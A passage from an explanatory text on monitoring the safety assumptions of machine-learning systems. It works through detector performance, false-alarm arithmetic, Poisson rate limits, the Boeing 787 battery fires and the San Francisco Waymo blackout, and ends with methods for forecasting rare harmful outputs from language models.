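If the smallest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, the convoy stops relying on the sign reader and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

### Predicting the model's errors

Detectors in the third family examine what the model does with an input. Dario and colleagues used a method called box abstraction.

1. Run the model on the training images and keep only its correct detections.
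2. For each of these, save the vector of numbers from the model's last layer before the output.
3. Sort the vectors into groups and record the smallest and largest value of every coordinate in each group. These ranges form a box around the group.
4. In use, flag any detection whose vector lies outside every box.

This method inspects the numbers behind each detection, so in the warehouse it can't check the dangerous case, when the people-detector finds nobody.

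A detector that follows objects over time can partly fill the gap. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 paper, describes a monitor with written rules, one of which covers a pedestrian who disappears from the model's output without leaving the scene. In 100 difficult runs, the model failed its safety requirement 31 times without any internal warning. The paper reports that the monitor caught 29 of those failures and raised no false alarms in normal runs. It attributes a miss to a gap in the written rules. In the warehouse, such a rule would catch a worker who collapses in view of the camera. It would miss a mechanic who was already lying down when the vehicle came round the corner, because the detector would have no earlier track of the mechanic.

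### The three families on one landing task

Dario and colleagues tested their three detectors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from the model's training data. They counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely. By this strict standard, it was wrong on about 20 per 100 images. The table gives their results per 100 images.

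| Detectors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers let through | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unlike the training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model likely to be wrong | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three detectors together caught about half of the errors, with little overlap in which errors each caught. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the families complement each other, but acknowledge that the system rejects too many good answers for safety-critical use.

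The result looks weaker when compared with chance. Together, the three detectors rejected 40.8 of every 100 images and caught 9.7 of the 20.2 errors. Rejecting as many images at random would have caught 8.2. The operating-conditions detector caught 4.6 errors, compared with 4.1 expected by chance, and the unfamiliar-input detector caught 4.1, compared with 3.9. Only the third detector clearly beat chance, catching 4.0 errors compared with 2.1. Detectors that reject at random would also catch mostly different errors, so a lack of overlap is weak evidence that detectors do better than chance.

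The ranking changed when the team degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 images in 100. The unfamiliar-input detector rejected all 82, while the third detector caught fewer than 5. But the unfamiliar-input detector reacts to changes in the image even when the model can still handle them. Under the lightest noise, the model was still right on 68 images in 100, yet the detector rejected nearly every image. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, it rejected 16 per cent of the wrong answers and 22 per cent of the correct ones, which is worse than rejecting answers at random.

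Salvi and colleagues included a random detector in their test on road photographs. It caught errors in 20 per cent of all images. Two standard classifiers trained to catch errors did so in 18 and 19 per cent, and rejected nearly as many correct answers as the random detector. Salvi and colleagues' own detector, which uses readable rules, rejected few answers of any kind, correct or wrong. It caught none of the missed objects that could have led to hitting a stopped car, although there were only about ten such images.

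Results from live operation are scarcer still. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine tested the monitoring in a live system. A team that buys a detector should therefore test it on its own site against a random detector that rejects equally often.

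### How many alarms are real

Suppose the warehouse installs a detector for assumption A, a program that searches the ceiling-camera pictures for people on the floor. It detects 90 per cent of them and raises one false alarm per 1,000 vehicle-hours. If people lie in the lanes at the highest rate A allows, there will be two cases a year in the fleet's 200,000 vehicle-hours. The detector will then raise an average of 1.8 true alarms and 200 false ones a year, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be real.

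The general formula appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). If p is the share of cases in which the event occurs, TPR the share of events that the detector catches and FPR the share of uneventful cases in which it raises an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

As p shrinks, the second term comes to make up most of the denominator. In the warehouse, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add 0.2 true alarms a year. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per 111,000 hours.

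Test sets hide this problem because they usually contain far more failures than real use does. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for failed runs by AI agents, tested on 165 runs of which 144 were failures. The detector caught 63 per cent of the failures and flagged 10 per cent of the good runs, and at least 97 per cent of its alarms were real. The paper then applies these rates to more realistic conditions, in which fewer runs fail. A quarter of the alarms would be real if 5 per cent of runs failed, and 6 per cent would be real if 1 per cent failed.

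Whether 200 false alarms a year are tolerable depends on what each one sets off. Looking at four ceiling-camera pictures a week takes a few minutes, but stopping the fleet four times a week is expensive, and after a month the staff would probably ignore the alarm or disconnect it. Somebody also has to confirm each alarm before it counts towards the rate, because the false alarms alone would exceed the threshold of six in A's record within two weeks.

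A second program can help confirm alarms. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. Three or four alarms a year remain, and nearly half of them, 1.6 a year, are true. However, the two programs together catch only 81 per cent of cases. The calculation also assumes that they make mistakes independently. If a heap of overalls triggers both, most of the benefit disappears.

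Repeated testing adds false alarms. A statistical test that wrongly reports a change 5 per cent of the time has a 79 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 30 daily runs. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), with daily batches of fewer than 200 samples, a common measure, the population stability index, raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days. A stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests reduced false alarms from other methods but made them less sensitive to real changes.

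A monitor may score a language model's text at every step, which creates many chances for a false alarm within a single answer. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that the score crosses the threshold at any step of a safe answer. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a safe answer of 1,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

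### Holds, violated and unknown

Assumption B needs almost none of this arithmetic, because one confirmed case of a vehicle driving in less than 50 lux refutes it. Low readings also need to be confirmed here, because a dusty sensor gives the same low reading as a dark hall. An electrician can check by wiping the sensor.

A sensor that has lost power raises no alarm, so a monitor that can show only "holds" or "violated" would continue to show that the assumption holds. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that a monitor should classify each condition as established, violated or unknown, with "unknown" covering evidence that is missing, out of date, ambiguous or of doubtful origin. Engineers can treat the absence of a detected violation as proof only if someone has shown that the monitor would detect every violation.

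For the light sensor the three readings follow from its margin of error. If it reports r lux and can be wrong by up to e, then B

- holds if r − e ≥ 50;
- is violated if r + e < 50;
- is unknown otherwise, or if no fresh reading has arrived.

With an error of 10 lux, a reading of 55 means the true value is between 45 and 65, so the answer is "unknown".

*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) applies the same logic to the connections between a robot's software parts. Let L be the set of connections the design requires and Π the set it permits. At any time, the observer has established that the connections in ℓ exist and cannot rule out those in a larger set u. The verdict is "pass" if every required connection is known to exist and every forbidden one has been ruled out (L ⊆ ℓ and u ⊆ Π). It is "fail" if a required connection has been ruled out or a forbidden one is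 known to exist (L ⊈ u or ℓ ⊈ Π). Otherwise it is "unknown", because one unanswered query does not prove that a part is absent.

"Holds" also has a limited meaning for an assumption that something will never happen, because a monitor observes only a finite part of a run that may continue indefinitely (*Runtime Verification*, lecture notes, 2026). The light sensor can show that B is false, but it can confirm only that B has held so far.

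The warehouse needs a separate response to "unknown", because treating it as "holds" would let a dead sensor remove the protection without anyone noticing, and treating it as "violated" would stop the fleet every time a radio message is lost. A sensible middle course is to let a vehicle finish its current aisle at walking pace and then park until somebody has checked the sensor. Assumption A is also unknown for any hours when the ceiling cameras were off, so the team should leave those hours out of the exposure when it estimates the rate.

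### When the check comes too late

Suppose the light sensor takes a reading once a minute and the vehicles travel at 2 metres a second. If the lights and the interlock fail just after a reading, a vehicle drives up to 120 metres in the dark before the next one. With ten readings a second it drives 20 centimetres, plus its braking distance. For a check to prevent harm,

time between checks + time to process the reading + time to respond < time from the assumption's failure to the harm

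In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) use the term "in-time detection" for finding a hazardous state early enough to act before an accident. In a model of a car's emergency brake, they placed monitors on the sensor data, the messages between parts and the control program. A monitor close to the original fault can raise the alarm before the fault reaches the brakes.

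Periodic checks, however frequent, are not enough when an assumption can fail arbitrarily soon before an irreversible action. Gopinath notes that evidence from the moment of checking does not show that the assumption held throughout the action that followed. For example, an AI agent that confirms its permission to make payments every hour could send money at 10:02 after its owner withdrew permission at 10:01. Checking every minute would shorten the gap but not eliminate it. Designers can solve this by making the check part of the payment, so that the bank's system refuses any transfer without valid permission at that moment. Where that is impossible, they need a limit on how quickly the condition can change, or a safety margin large enough to cover the gap.

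With assumption A's monthly count, the team will learn within a month or so if people on the floor have become more common than the design allows. A check this slow can't help the person who is on the floor today, but it is fast enough for deciding whether to retrain the model or lower the speed limit.

The response can also depend on the assumption that just failed. If a vehicle reacts to darkness by driving back to its dock, it steers by the camera that no longer works. Gopinath warns against this kind of fallback. A warehouse vehicle can avoid the problem by stopping, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or holding a load.

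### Can a detector for unfamiliar inputs cover unforeseen failures?

The detectors for A and B cannot catch an event that nobody foresaw, such as the worker carrying a mirror. A detector for unfamiliar inputs appears able to catch such events because it needs no list of hazards. The argument is that whatever the designers failed to foresee will also be missing from the training data, so the detector will flag it as unusual.

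The mirror is a counterexample because, although the situation is new, the empty floor it reflects is probably the most common image in the training set.

The same problem occurs with ordinary photographs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a widely used object-detection model that found 64.3 per cent of the people in a standard set of test photographs. After three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs were used to reject the most unusual-looking photographs, the model found between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent of the people in those that remained, so the methods barely reduced the share of people it missed. People who appear small, partly hidden or in odd postures are hard to detect, and photographs of them can still resemble the training data.

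Another objection is that the detector may fail on the same inputs as the model, because many methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs use the model's own confidence or internal features. The simplest computes s(x) = max_c p(c|x), the highest probability the model assigns to any answer c for input x, and flags the input if s(x) is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this measures uncertainty about which of the known categories to choose. An input from outside all the categories can still produce a confident answer. For example, training a model only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn the features that distinguish a dog from both.

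Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A method that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar pictures, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the model to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. In a broader test, the researchers set confidence-based detectors for 14 image models to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones. For a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, they accepted over 90 per cent of the inputs from two unfamiliar collections of text.

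The usual fixes had limited success. A very large model pretrained on internet images still had features that could not separate some new inputs from familiar ones, though Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many categories generally improves detection. Training a model to be unsure about a sample of strange images reduced its accuracy on familiar objects in altered conditions by more than 10 per cent.

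A better reply to the shared blind spot is to bring in a second model that learned from different data. Zimmermann and colleagues compared the object-finding model's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Two small networks turn each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the detector computes the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

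They trained these networks on photographs labelled by whether the object-finding model had missed anybody, so that the two lists point in similar directions when the model has found everyone. The detector rejects a photograph if s(x) is below 0.843, a threshold chosen to give a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Among the photographs it accepted, the object-finding model found 84.5 per cent of the people, up from 64.3. The detector does not locate the people who were missed, so a vehicle would have to slow down for every rejected photograph.

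This is the strongest measured result considered here, and it also answers the objection about familiar-looking inputs. It supports the original argument less well, because the detector learned from labelled examples of past failures and its advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, craft objects, tattoos and pictures of bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. On sketches, one of the unfamiliar-input methods did better than the detector, which suggests that these methods are most useful when the input looks unfamiliar.

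Two models that use the same camera will both miss anything it cannot record. The mirror would cause both to miss the worker, because the worker's image never reaches the lens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns more generally that redundant parts may depend on the same software, calibration or power supply. A ceiling camera would help in the warehouse because it views the worker from another direction.

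The last objection is that in some settings, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably from familiar ones alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves this mathematically, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it can be true even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two, and the examples don't determine which is right.

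Detection is possible under further conditions, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data often satisfy them. One condition is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

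The minimum distance τ is also an engineering assumption, and the mirror violates it. A team that relies on a detector for unfamiliar inputs should therefore keep an assumption record for it. The record should state which kinds of change the detector is expected to catch, such as smeared lenses, fog and failing cameras, and how often it caught them in trials on site. The warehouse still needs a detector for the hazard itself, because some causes leave the picture looking normal. Ceiling cameras could do this by reporting every vehicle that moves towards a person without braking.

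## Measuring how often a rare event happens

The record for assumption A cites a similar site where staff logged three people on the floor in 400,000 vehicle-hours. Dividing the count by the exposure gives an estimated rate of 0.75 per 100,000 vehicle-hours, which is below the assumed limit of one. But such a small count makes the estimate uncertain. A site with twice that rate would still log three people or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, and a site that logged nobody would get an implausible estimate of zero. So the team also needs an upper limit, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the count.

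### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose events happen at a constant rate of λ per hour and independently of one another. Divide n hours into m intervals, each so short that it contains at most one event, with probability λn/m. The chance that every interval is empty is (1 − λn/m)^m, which approaches e^(−λn) as the intervals shrink. By similar reasoning, the chance of exactly k events is

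P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, and λn is the expected count. For assumption A at its limit, λn is two people a year.

Now suppose n hours pass without an event. The higher the true rate, the less likely such a clean record is. The rate at which it would have only a 5 per cent chance is the solution of

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this limit, fewer than one in twenty records of the same length would contain no events. The probability that the true rate is below the limit need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before counting began.

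One event-free year in the warehouse gives an upper limit of 3/200,000, or 1.5 events per 100,000 vehicle-hours, which is too high to confirm assumption A. To confirm it, the team needs 300,000 event-free vehicle-hours, or a year and a half of operation. If the detector catches only 90 per cent of the people on the floor, the limit becomes 3/(0.9n), where n is the number of vehicle-hours, and the team needs about 333,000 hours.

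When the count is not zero, a larger number replaces the three. This number is the expected count at which the chance of seeing that many events or fewer would be 5 per cent.

| People found | Number that replaces the three | Upper limit after one year, per 100,000 hours | Hours needed to confirm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.5 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 2.4 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.1 | 630,000 |
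| 3 | 7.75 | 3.9 | 775,000 |

The last column matters because a true assumption often fails the event-free test. Even if people lay on the floor at half the assumed rate, the fleet would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without finding someone there. The team must not restart the clock after each event, because an event-free stretch of 300,000 hours will eventually occur whatever the true rate.

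By the same method, three people in 400,000 hours gives an upper limit of 1.9 per 100,000. The designers' reason for believing A therefore supports it as a best guess, but is compatible with nearly twice the rate in A.

A count below A's threshold of six also doesn't show that A is true. If the real rate were double the assumed one, the fleet would reach six in only about one year in five. A year with three people on the floor neither confirms nor refutes A, so the correct entry for that year is "unknown".

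### The Boeing 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each made of eight cells. On 7 January 2013, one of these batteries caught fire in an aircraft parked in Boston. Nine days later, another failed in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu.

These are the two events that Leveson cites against stated rates. The official US investigation report, the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), confirms that Boeing assumed a rate of one in 10 million flight hours and that the exposure was less than 52,000 flight hours. Boeing's rate was for cell venting, in which a cell releases gas, smoke or electrolyte, and both events involved venting.

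At the assumed rate, the expected count over that exposure was 52,000/10,000,000 = 0.0052. The chance of at least one event was

1 − e^(−0.0052) ≈ 0.5 per cent

and the chance of two or more was

1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 1 in 74,000

The first event was already good evidence against the rate Boeing had assumed, and the second made bad luck a very unlikely explanation. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but they do set a lower limit. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate was at least one event in about 146,000 hours, 68 times the assumed rate.

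GS Yuasa, the manufacturer, had about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design in service and knew of no failures. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the companies calculated the assumed rate from this record, using the Poisson distribution with zero failures, a confidence level of 60 per cent and an adjustment for cell size.

At 60 per cent confidence, the three in the rule of three becomes −ln(0.4) = 0.92. Using 95 per cent would have made the estimated rate 3.3 times higher, or about one event in 3 million hours. Even at that rate, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours would have been 1 in 7,000, so the lenient confidence level explains little of the error.

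The larger problem was the exposure, because an hour in an industrial installation counts as evidence about an hour of flight only if the two put similar stress on the cell. Only the aircraft's cells go through repeated changes of altitude, for example. The NTSB accepted that the calculation followed industry practice for components used under similar conditions, but found no documented comparison of the two uses. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the calculation was probably inappropriate. AIN's *Boeing, FAA Describe 787 Battery Certification Process* (2013) reports that Sinnett, who described the estimate for Boeing, said it could not account for every possible way of short-circuiting a cell.

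Boeing also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to its neighbours, which made the first assumption dangerous. Its safety assessment never identified this second belief as an assumption. The belief rested on a single documented test from 2006, in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell and the others did not vent. At 95 per cent confidence, one test without a spread shows only that the chance p of a spread is at most 95 per cent (from 1 − p = 0.05). The test also left out the wire that grounds the battery case in the aircraft. When the Japanese investigators repeated the test in three set-ups, the failure spread in the two with a grounded case but not in the one without.

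On the day of the second event, the two Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the American fleet. In April 2013 the FAA allowed flights to resume with a modified battery. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to identify and justify key assumptions when they certify new technology. The Japan Transport Safety Board asked the FAA to review the estimated failure rate. The enclosure was probably the most valuable change, because it made the aircraft's safety depend much less on how rarely a cell vents.

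### Missed events and changing exposure

The Poisson calculation assumes that the team sees every event, or knows what share it misses. Suppose the warehouse team tests its ceiling-camera detector by placing a mannequin on the floor 20 times, and the detector finds it 18 times. That suggests the detector finds 90 per cent of events, but the result is also compatible with a true share as low as 72 per cent. A cautious team would then want about 420,000 event-free hours instead of 333,000. Tests with mannequins in open aisles are also weak evidence of how well the detector finds mechanics under a conveyor belt, where no camera has a clear view. The detector could miss all of them, and collecting more event-free hours would not correct for that.

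A single rate also applies only to the mix of conditions in which it was measured. Suppose the night shift accounts for 20,000 of the fleet's 200,000 hours. An event-free year gives an upper limit of 1.5 per 100,000 hours overall, but 15 per 100,000 for the night shift alone. If the company moves most of its work to the night, the overall limit no longer applies.

Flight hours may also be a poor measure of exposure for batteries. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that all known venting events on the 787, including the third, in January 2014, happened in cold January weather, and that low temperatures during overnight stops may have contributed. If cold did contribute, the number of cold nights would be a better measure.

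For learned components, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that one overall failure probability is rarely adequate, because performance depends so strongly on the surroundings. They divide the operating conditions into situations. Two values each for rain, wind and time of day, for example, make eight. Each situation keeps its own record of successes and failures, and the overall estimate weights the situations by how often they occur:

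overall failure rate = sum over all situations of (share of operation in the situation × failure rate in it)

They also attach an uncertainty to each situation. With r observations it is

u = W / (r + W)

where W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two. A situation with 18 observations has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with 1,998 has an uncertainty of 0.001. An engineer can therefore see that a good average comes mostly from dry days and that nobody knows much about windy nights.

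However, every division leaves less evidence in each part. The method also assumes that the chance of failure is roughly constant within a situation, which adds a new entry to the assumption records.

### What an update does to the count

When the team retrains the people-detector, it has to restart the count of how often a vehicle fails to brake for a person lying on the floor, because that rate depends on the detector. The team can continue the count for assumption A, because how often people lie on the floor depends on the staff and the building.

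With a new version every month, each version would accumulate only about 16,700 hours. An event-free month gives an upper limit of 18 events per 100,000 hours, twelve times the limit from an event-free year. A team can count hours from older versions only by arguing that the new version is no worse in the respect that matters, perhaps after running both on the same recordings, and that argument is an assumption that can be wrong.

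A change in hardware also calls for a separate count. The Japan Transport Safety Board counts three battery events on the 787 in less than 250,000 flight hours, but this total mixes two designs. The third event happened on a parked aircraft that was delivered in June 2013, after the redesign, according to the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau (JCAB). Subtracting the first 52,000 hours leaves one event in roughly 200,000 hours for the new design. At the rate Boeing once assumed, one venting in 10 million flight hours, the expected count would have been 0.02, so the redesign had probably not made venting that rare. But the JCAB inspection found no damage around the enclosure, so this event would add to a count of all ventings but not to a count of ventings that damaged the aircraft, which would still be zero for the new design.

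Large fleets rebuild their evidence faster after an update. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars drive over four million miles a week (Waymo (2026)). One week without an event would give an upper limit of 0.75 events per million miles. This limit applies to events that affect one car at a time.

### When events arrive together: the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

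On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to the utility, PG&E, the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to its state regulator that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

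By then the delays were affecting the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m., met a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

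The size of the failure depends on what one counts. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a later filing, it listed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and said that the car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of them. It added that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 manual retrievals and over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars entered the area, so many must have stopped more than once.

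Observers missed events too. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such cases involving driverless cars. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents in its records, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks this figure is far too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo said that the outage caused a concentrated spike in requests, which created a backlog, and that the slow answers added to the congestion. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked during smaller outages. Waymo has not said that it planned its staffing around an average number of requests. It is an inference, supported by simple arithmetic, that an average rate would have hidden the danger.

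Suppose ten people at a remote-assistance centre each answer one request a minute, and 2,400 requests arrive in a day. The average is 1.7 a minute, so the centre appears to have six times the capacity it needs. If half of those requests arrive within one hour, the daily rate is the same, but during that hour the centre receives 20 a minute and answers ten. By the end of the hour 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another hour.

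Outsiders cannot run this calculation with real figures. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo did disclose that it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, which is enough only while few cars need help at once.

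Clustering may not be the whole explanation. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, which suggests that somebody has to free them in the right order. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Both views are consistent with a spike in requests, because weak management can go unnoticed until many requests arrive together.

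The Poisson model fails here because it assumes independent events. One substation fire affected hundreds of cars at once, so their requests were closer to one event than to hundreds. Millions of miles of normal driving give little evidence about such a day. For a citywide outage, the relevant exposure is the number of outages. If Waymo's cars had come through ten earlier outages without a backlog, the upper limit on the chance of a backlog in the next would have been 26 per cent, from (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. That limit would apply only to outages of a similar size, since a larger one would be outside the tested range.

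Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out. The company's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars in such a region need not contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the shared queue, which is a better remedy than a somewhat larger staff. It also makes the 7,000 crossings weaker evidence of how the cars will now behave, because some were made with human confirmation.

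The warehouse can watch for clusters by counting over short periods as well as long ones. If two people a year lie on the floor independently of each other, two should do so on the same day about once in 180 years. Two on one hot afternoon would therefore almost certainly have a common cause, such as heat or a gas leak. Because two is well below the yearly threshold of six, A's record needs a second threshold of two in a day.

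## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A developer who runs 1,000 test queries through a language model without a failure can set an upper limit of three failures per 1,000 queries, by the rule of three. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, and at that limit, every billion queries would produce three million failures. For a serious failure, such as giving usable instructions for a nerve agent, the developer needs to assume a failure rate closer to one in a billion. A test of practical size would almost certainly contain no such failure, even if the true rate were a thousand times higher than assumed.

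### What testing alone can establish

Aircraft designers faced this problem decades earlier. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and it is difficult to show that a system meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the requirement is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

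Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a test would take. If the chance of failure in a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10^(−9)) ≈ 10^10 hours

One copy of the system, running continuously, would fail on average once every 1.1 million years. Ten copies running in parallel would take an average of 114,000 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would still leave the rate very uncertain.

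Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. By the same formula, a model that has answered 1,000 queries without failure has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and a 1 per cent chance of getting through the next 99,000.

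Better odds require a reason to believe, before the test, that failures are rare. In conventional engineering, much of that belief comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider such understanding infeasible for learned components because their inner workings are opaque. They would surround such a component with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes.

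Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and to whatever judges the results. A developer could generate millions of answers from a language model, but a program would have to judge them, and that program could have blind spots, as the warehouse's ceiling cameras do.

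### A probability for every query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to learn more from each test query. An ordinary test records whether the model's answer was harmful. But a language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability.

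A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same query and counting the harmful ones. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, the tester can calculate the probability directly, because the model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. Either way, a test with no harmful answers still provides information. A query with a one in 100 chance of a harmful answer is more worrying than one with a one in a trillion chance, even if the model refused both.

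The largest probabilities matter most because a few queries often carry most of the risk. Larger deployments also include more extreme queries. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and they use it to forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.5
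- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of n answers shows the behaviour, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

### Extending the trend to a larger deployment

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard forms, once suitably rescaled. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel form, applies to a transformed version of the elicitation probability. In that case, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. The method has five steps:

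1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores. About i/m of the queries score at least as high as the i-th highest, so i/m estimates S(ψ), the share of queries above that score.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, through these ten points.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n. This is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
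5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and, on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Under the method, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor, here two-thirds.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
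|---|---|
| 1,000 (the evaluation) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

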